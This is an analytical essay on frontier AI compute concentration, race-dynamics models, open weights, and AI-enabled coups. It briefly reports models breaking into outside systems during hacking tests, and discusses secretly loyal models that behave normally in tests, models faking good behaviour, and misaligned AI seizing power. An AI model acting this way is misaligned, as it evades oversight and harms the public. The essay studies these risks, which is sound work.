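The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them; if it takes six, 12 million were running and they used about half. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, including recommendation systems and robotics.

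Spending figures are more recent and suggest that Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute over the whole year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's bill is about four-fifths of that average, but the ratio of computing power may be different, because prices differ and Epoch suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium for some of its chips.

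### What the concentration index shows

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market, which gives big companies extra weight, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, while a hundred equal companies score 100. With unrounded shares, the five developers score about 2,220.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800. Officials presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The market made up of the five developers is therefore highly concentrated by the 2023 standard but not by the 2010 one.

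This result is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because any five companies would count as highly concentrated if everyone else were left out. Even five companies of equal size would score 2,000. Adding developers lowers the score quickly. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If, for illustration, five Chinese developers had 200,000 each, the score for all ten developers would be about 1,680.

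The market can also be defined too broadly. If it covered all the AI compute in the world, 16 million H100-equivalents, the five would contribute only about 325 points, but it would include companies that use their chips to pick advertisements and aren't competing to build a frontier model. The most sensible market would include the Chinese developers, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and a few others. It would probably score a bit below 1,800, which is still fairly concentrated but far from a monopoly.

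### Who owns the chips

Most of the companies that use the most compute for frontier AI don't own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter. That was about three times as much as Google DeepMind was using. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

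OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic described its arrangements in the October 2026 prospectus for its share sale. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the same period, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

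Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed motives for renting compute to Anthropic, because they also invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They might also learn about Anthropic's plans from the compute it rents.

The most unusual supplier of compute is SpaceX, Elon Musk's company. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of its compute through 2029. The first covered all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of the compute that xAI had been using in December. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filing in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), the deals will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is nearly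 as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors also reports that, from early 2027, either side can end the deals with 90 days' notice.

Musk could take away a large part of Anthropic's compute within months. He is unlikely to do so as long as he mainly wants money, because he would lose an enormous amount of rent. But he started xAI because he distrusted the companies ahead of him, so he may not always put money first.

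Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors by renting data centres from fewer of them. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

### The suppliers upstream

There are even fewer companies further up the supply chain. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or about two-thirds. Google's own chips (TPUs) accounted for nearly 4 million more. Those two companies alone give chip design a score of about 4,600 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The choice of companies doesn't inflate this score, because the shares are of world supply.

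Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the AI chips mentioned in open research, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). That figure may overstate its dominance, because the largest developers publish little about their hardware and have more alternatives than a university does. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and has built software that moves work between them. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

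Developers can choose among four chip designers, but all four rely on the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips designed outside China, and it makes most of them in Taiwan. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. If either company stopped work, no developer could replace it within a few years. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the special memory that AI chips need.

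The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, which is a large part of why Chinese factories struggle to match TSMC's chips in quality or quantity. China's own supplier, Huawei, has still overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Tighter US export controls helped Huawei by interrupting Nvidia's sales.

### How far behind the others are

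Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their compute alone. Analysts usually measure the lag in months. Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, they find when the best closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI makes this comparison with an index that combines many tests of general ability. For hacking, the main sources are a separate Epoch index and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models itself.

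| Source | Ability | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Before 2026 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 was less far behind at hacking than it was overall. It was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February 2026. Open-weight models are therefore not necessarily further behind at hacking than at other things, and a difference of two or three months may reflect the choice of tests more than the models. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less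 capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because they leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, which are better. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow even when the lag in months stays the same. The four-month lag in 2026 amounted to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while the earlier three-month lag amounted to about 7.

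### Why so little compute goes so far

Developers with a small fraction of the world's chips can stay within half a year of the leaders, partly because training a finished model takes little of a big company's compute. The largest known training run is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch's figures. That is more than nine times the threshold in California's law. Running at full speed, the chips OpenAI had in December 2025 could have done it in about six days, and a company with a tenth as many would have needed about two months. Chips never run at full speed for a whole training run, so the real times would be perhaps two or three times longer, but the smaller company could still finish within a year.

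This estimate may leave out a larger training run, because about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

The leading developers use most of their compute for things other than final training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest on research and development.

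A company that follows the leader can skip many of those experiments. It knows that something worked because a competitor is selling it, and can often learn how from published research. It can also train its model on the leader's outputs, as Musk seemed to admit xAI had done. This makes catching up much cheaper than leading, but a developer that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the company it copies.

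Chinese developers may also have more compute than the ownership figures show. Epoch's 5% excludes capacity they rent abroad and chips smuggled past US export controls. One estimate Epoch cites puts the number of smuggled chips at more than 100,000 in 2024 alone. That is a lot for a single developer, but far too few to close a gap of many millions.

On this evidence, a leading company can expect others to match a newly released model in roughly four to seven months. If a follower publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it too. Even when two developers have equally good models, one with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies, which would matter a lot if the copies were doing AI research. A six-month lead may not be a big advantage today, but it would be a far bigger one if AI were improving itself quickly, because by the time a follower matched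 a model, the leader would be several generations ahead.

### Fewer developers or more?

OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You. Spending by the big cloud companies, which buy most of the world's chips, has been growing by about 70% a year.

Customers are paying for much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A Chinese company with a big parent, such as Alibaba, can fund its models from sources other than AI revenue, but a start-up such as Moonshot can't do that forever.

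Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year, while the world's total only tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. The assumption about the world's total is reasonable, since Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The assumption about the two companies is more doubtful. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world GDP, and investors may not keep paying for such fast growth. If the two companies came to use most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

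SpaceX's deal with Anthropic fits the same pattern, because one of the leaders is now using chips that a trailing developer bought for itself. SpaceX is still trying to compete, though. Epoch reported in May that SpaceX was aiming to expand its second Memphis data centre to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI was using in December.

The number of developers who can follow the leaders closely is not shrinking. The lag in general ability has grown by only about a month, which is too little to mean much, and the lag in hacking was shorter in July 2026 than in most of 2025. New companies are still releasing models, and none of the nine serious developers has dropped out.

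Two or three companies will most likely lead, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the obvious candidates, and a larger group will be about half a year behind. Every company in both groups outside China would still depend on TSMC and ASML. The larger group could shrink if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights or if the leaders found a way to stop others from training on their models' outputs. A lag of more than a year would be a good sign that the group had started to shrink.

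## Is the world safer with few frontier developers or many?

The answer depends on the danger. More developers probably make a misaligned superintelligence more likely, because competitors push each other to hurry. For misuse, the number of developers matters less than what the least careful of them releases, since one dangerous model that anyone can download may be enough for a catastrophe.

### A model of the race

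The best-known model of how competition affects AI safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
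4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, which is worth more to it if it hates its rivals. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, each would have won anyway in only one case in *n*, so the added danger matters less to each team as the number of teams grows. The teams keep cutting until the added danger offsets the better chance of winning, at a safety level of µ /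 (*e* × *n*), or at total safety if that comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, so that talent can make twice as much difference as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
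|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. So does more knowledge of where each team stands, which surprised the three researchers. When every team knows this, the leader drops precautions until the second team would gain nothing by dropping its own. At the highest enmity, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.9 means a 10% risk and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk, however many other teams there are. Two closely matched teams can therefore be more dangerous than five with one far ahead. The best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are currently within four points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index.

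Extra teams can also make the race safer. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

### What the result depends on

In the 2013 model, the first team to finish wins everything. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals rapidly copy what a leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with one supplier. If so, a careful company that comes second loses only some sales, so it has much less reason to take risks. But if AI starts improving itself quickly, a small lead could become permanent, and the model would be closer to the truth.

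In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the analysis covers misalignment but not misuse. An AI from the company in sixth place could still help someone make a weapon.

The teams also face no penalty for recklessness short of the disaster itself. Drug companies also profit from being first, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by penalizing their failures. AI companies face weaker versions of all four. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Better liability law would help with ordinary accidents, but it can't deter extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

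Reducing the winner's gains would help in much the same way as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits from AI. A company that expects a share of its rival's windfall has less reason to take risks to beat it.

Finally, each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and if AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses at times to let safety research catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. So two companies that care only about profit might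 still restrain themselves if they thought the danger was high enough.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If a company can hide its progress, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to gamble in a single bet, but in a long contest it lets each side see that the other is holding back. Frontier development is a long contest, so their newer result is probably the better guide, and it is a reason to worry about how much the leading companies keep private.

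In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance that the game would end after each later round. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about billion-dollar companies, but the result suggests that regulators should watch the developers just behind the leaders as closely as they watch the leaders.

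### From one lab to five

Two newer models deal directly with the number of competitors. In one, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed instead of safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They have reason to continue because a firm that dropped out would still be exposed to whatever the others built.

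Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar argument. In the model, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all, but each lab considers only its own share of the danger it adds, while it keeps the full benefit of getting ahead. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

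| Competing labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

By the same formula, a single lab would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6%, because it would have no competitors.

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that three labs would use half their compute for research. How risk changes with the number of labs is more interesting than its absolute level. Going from one lab to two adds 47 percentage points of risk, while going from three to five adds only six. If that is roughly right, shrinking the field from nine serious developers to five would reduce the risk very little. But part of the levelling off is artificial,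 because four labs already use as much compute for research as the model allows.

The table is also based on the assumption that extra labs add danger only by making every lab hurry. When Gan instead assigns each lab a fixed risk of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises. Competition does much less harm when the starting point is 25% instead of 75%. The difference between three labs that race and three that all follow the same speed limit falls from 69 points to 21.

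In all of these models, competition between a few close rivals can be very dangerous. None of the models can measure how dangerous it is in reality, because researchers had to choose the numbers that matter most.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if no developer cared about winning, more developers would mean more chances for one of them to make a bad decision. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing something it should not, the chance that at least one does is:

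1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 5%, that is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty.

This is the unilateralist's curse, mentioned earlier as a reason founders overrate their own carefulness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of agents, even when they all want what is best for the world. Suppose an action does harm equal to the typical error (one standard deviation) in people's estimates of its value. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with nine, roughly the number of serious AI developers, it is 79%.

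One of their historical examples resembles the question of open weights. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. One magazine was enough to make the information public, and nobody could take it back.

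Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone pool their evidence first, or agree to follow a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can demand more evidence before acting. In one example with four agents, each should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the safety concerns. The next year, they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

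A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, and the original paper concedes that history partly supports it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Many scientific advances also began with someone almost everyone else thought was wrong. But those people's mistakes could rarely have killed millions, and the case for deferring to others is much stronger when a mistake would be enormous and permanent.

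The simple formula overstates the chance that at least one developer makes the mistake and understates the chance that they all do, because real developers aren't independent. They use similar tests, hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers. If five developers always reached the same judgement, the chance that at least one made the mistake would fall from 23% to 5%, but the chance that all five made it would rise from about one in three million to 5%.

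Developers also react to each other. Once one company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, another can argue that publishing a similar one adds little harm, so the first mistake makes a second more likely.

Some developers are more careful than others. Suppose four of them each have a 1% chance of making the mistake and the fifth has a 21% chance. The average is still 5%, and the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 24%. Closing one of the careful companies would lower this by less than one percentage point, while closing the careless one would lower it to about 4%. A government that tries to reduce misuse only by having fewer developers may therefore remove the wrong ones.

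### Open weights or closed?

In July 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued in public about who should have powerful models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone could download. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued on 24 July that open-weight models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and he organised a letter supporting such models. Four days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a few companies and governments.

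Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. He called for mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chips, and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but not for a blanket ban on open weights. OpenAI's Sam Altman took a middle position. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that his company supports investment in open-weight AI while selling closed models, and that he wants the government to be able to slow development in an emergency.

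**The case for openness** starts with defence. A hospital or a small software company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and look for security flaws before an attacker finds them. It doesn't have to rely on a developer that might raise the price or cut off access. Outside researchers can also inspect an open-weight model, alter it and repeat each other's experiments. With a closed model, they can do only what the company allows. If one company makes a bad update or shuts down, people can switch to another model.

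**The case for keeping weights closed** is that the developer keeps control of the model after release. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, ban an account, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it where nobody is watching.

Whether it is safer to have few developers or many depends on the weapon. In cybersecurity, an AI that finds a flaw can often help to fix it, so wide access may favour defenders if they act quickly. An engineered virus is harder to defend against, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The argument that wide access helps defenders is therefore much stronger for models that can hack than for models that could help make a biological weapon. Testing each model for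 dangerous abilities and withholding the weights of those that fail makes more sense than a general rule for or against openness. This is fairly close to Amodei's position.

Huang's best reply is that American rules don't bind Moonshot. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier, so if American developers stopped releasing weights, the spread of a dangerous ability would be delayed by perhaps that long unless Chinese developers also withheld theirs. That delay is still useful if companies use it to help defenders fix their systems, but much less useful if the danger is a biological virus.

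Governments are poorly prepared to supervise open-weight models after release. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for the indicator that covered control of data, supply chains and open-source AI together.

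When the concern is misalignment, openness has different risks and benefits. Outsiders may notice a fault that a company missed or preferred not to report. But if the fault turns out to be dangerous after thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can shut down every copy.

Gan argues that if every lab immediately published all its discoveries about capability, no lab could get ahead and the incentive to race would disappear. Open weights don't achieve this, because a company that publishes a finished model usually keeps many of its experiments private and may have a better model running internally. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who would receive the discoveries too.

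### When everyone makes the same mistake

Having many developers keeps a single error from reaching everyone only if the developers make different errors. Today they have a lot in common, including training models from human preferences. If that method teaches models to look well behaved to the people judging them, instead of being well behaved, it could do so at every company. Training on the outputs of a competitor's model may also pass on some of that model's faults.

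Some evidence suggests that similar models go wrong in similar ways. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability, as Axios reported. Two companies are too few to tell how common shared failures are, but these were two of the three leading developers, and both say they take safety seriously.

The number of companies is a poor measure of how many independent chances there are to get alignment right. Twenty companies that adapt the same open-weight model have made roughly one attempt between them, so openness can reduce diversity even as it increases the number of developers. A tenth company that copies the leaders makes everyone hurry a little more without adding much of an independent attempt, but one that tried a really different approach to alignment might be worth the extra competition.

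Similarity may also make the race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike. It also finds that competition can delay releases, even with more competitors, because each company has a reason to let a rival take the risk of going first and then learn from what happens.

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose replacing a few general models with thousands of specialised ones. A router would send each question to a suitable model, and independent judge models would assess the specialists for qualities such as accuracy and bias. They argue that a specialist is easier to test and can be repaired without damaging the rest of the system. Most of them work for Martian, a company that develops model routers, so they have an interest in the idea. The design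 is a sensible way to answer legal or medical questions, but it would do less about the danger of superintelligence. Companies pursuing superintelligence want general ability, and judges trained in the same way might all miss the same deception.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

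One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and release unsafe systems. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

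| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new efforts | Chance of catastrophe, practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts rated competition and the concentration of power as almost equally severe. The uncertainty ranges for their chances of catastrophe were 12% to 22% for competition and 12% to 25% for concentration. The experts evidently saw danger both in a crowded race and in a world where a few groups control AI, but nobody asked them how many developers would be safest.

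They were more hopeful about reducing the danger from competition. One anonymous participant thought developers could ease competition by setting up a jointly owned insurance company, which would set minimum standards and let them police each other. The same person was less confident about competition between countries.

A "catastrophe" in this study could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to democracy, so 16.6% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The risks also overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Each expert rated only subjects they said they knew, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Forecasters with good track records tend to give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities. Comparisons between the risks are also rough, because a partly different group of 34 to 163 experts rated each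 one.

### One project instead of many

If rivalry is the problem, one answer is to have a single developer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Others want an international project, often comparing it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would give one international body the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI.

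A single project could take its time, use its best safety methods everywhere and keep the weights of dangerous models in a few well-guarded places. It could also stop without worrying that a competitor would carry on. In Gan's model, having no competitor accounts for almost the entire difference between a 75% risk and a 6% one.

A national project would get only part of that benefit, and perhaps little of it, because it would end only the race at home. In the 2013 model, if everyone knows everyone's capability, merging five companies with an enmity of 0.5 into two national projects with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 45% to 42%. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%. A national project therefore helps much more if it doesn't turn a commercial race into a military one, as a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project is likely to do.

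*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. It also argues that a race between the United States and China would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the related objection that a country might sabotage a rival's attempt to monopolise superintelligence before it succeeded.

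The Manhattan Project is also a warning that a large government programme can continue after the fear that justified it has faded. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped to start Britain's atomic bomb work because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which carried on without him.

An international project would also end the race between countries, but only if every country able to compete joined and stayed. Any one member could then block what the others want, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example. Governments would also need to stop anyone from building a rival system outside the project. This would be easier because few companies can make advanced chips, though that will help less as China's own chip industry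 improves.

If the world had only one frontier developer and it was wrong about alignment, no competitor would be using a different method, so nobody could compare results. Secrecy would make this worse, because fewer outsiders could check the work. A single project would also put the world's most powerful technology under one chain of command, which is a large part of why critics fear a seizure of power.

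A government could instead run a careful laboratory alongside the private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry and consolidation can each make people better off in some circumstances. A public laboratory would add another developer, but it would not need to be first. It could publish what it learns about safety and test methods that companies have no commercial reason to try.

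## Could the people who run these companies use their systems to take power?

The people who run these companies could not take power with today's systems. AI cannot yet run an army or an administration, and the companies depend on governments. The worry is about the systems the companies hope to build and who would give those systems orders.

The fullest version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. That person might be a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company.

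### Why a coup needs many people

Coup plotters, like rulers, depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The elite unit they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In a hypothetical plot that needs 500 people, if each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 5%. Replacing the other 495 with copies of one AI model wouldn't restore the original chance of exposure, because the copies would probably all make the same choice. The outcome could then depend more on whether that model obeys than on the consciences of hundreds of people.

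Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors. One is **AI openly loyal to a leader**. As AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, a president could insist that they obey him instead of the law.

**Secret loyalty** would be harder to notice. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve him while behaving normally in tests. Governments might then install it in their armed forces without knowing about the loyalty. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

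The remaining factor is **exclusive access**. A few people in a company or government might have a far better model than anyone else has and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over. The heads of AI companies are especially well placed to do this, because they can use their best models before anyone outside knows what those models can do.

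Exclusive access to an AI system could let a company's leaders take power only if the company had a big lead over its rivals, which no company has at present. That could change quickly if AI began improving itself.

A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI completely, because he would have got rid of the people who could check it. A misaligned system might keep the power for itself. This might deter a careful person, but a reckless one who tried anyway would create a risk of losing control of the AI as well as a risk of tyranny.

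### What the leaders say

OpenAI's founders were already arguing in private emails in 2017 about whether one of them might become a dictator. The frankest public statement by a current leader is from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, listed those he feared might use AI to seize power, from most to least worrying:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
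2. democracies with advanced AI
3. other undemocratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to include AI companies as the last group. They control the data centres and know best how to use the models, and some are in daily contact with many millions of people, whom they could try to "brainwash". But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to build for a takeover would be illegal or very suspicious. These are good reasons to put AI companies last, even though that order suits Amodei.

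Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies that concern AI companies are rather thin. Amodei thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be good enough. He suggested that companies might promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. He said these ideas might be valuable, but did not say that Anthropic had adopted them. The next month he told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how concentrated power had become, "almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

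Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that superintelligence should be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". In October 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that he was uncomfortable building an "enormous robot army" if they could later oust him. He was arguing for more voting power, and Tesla is designing the robots for factories and homes. But whatever he meant by "robot army", a founder who thinks he must keep personal control of one is close to what Davidson and colleagues worry about.

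### Richer than Rockefeller

Amodei estimates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk had roughly $700 billion in January. But Rockefeller's wealth did not stop the Supreme Court from breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. At its peak, the company had refined about 90% of America's oil.

Industrialists also needed the state when they used force. During a strike in 1892, Andrew Carnegie's steel company sent about 300 private guards to take back its plant in Homestead, Pennsylvania. The workers fought them for a day and made them surrender. The company got the plant back only after the governor sent in thousands of militiamen.

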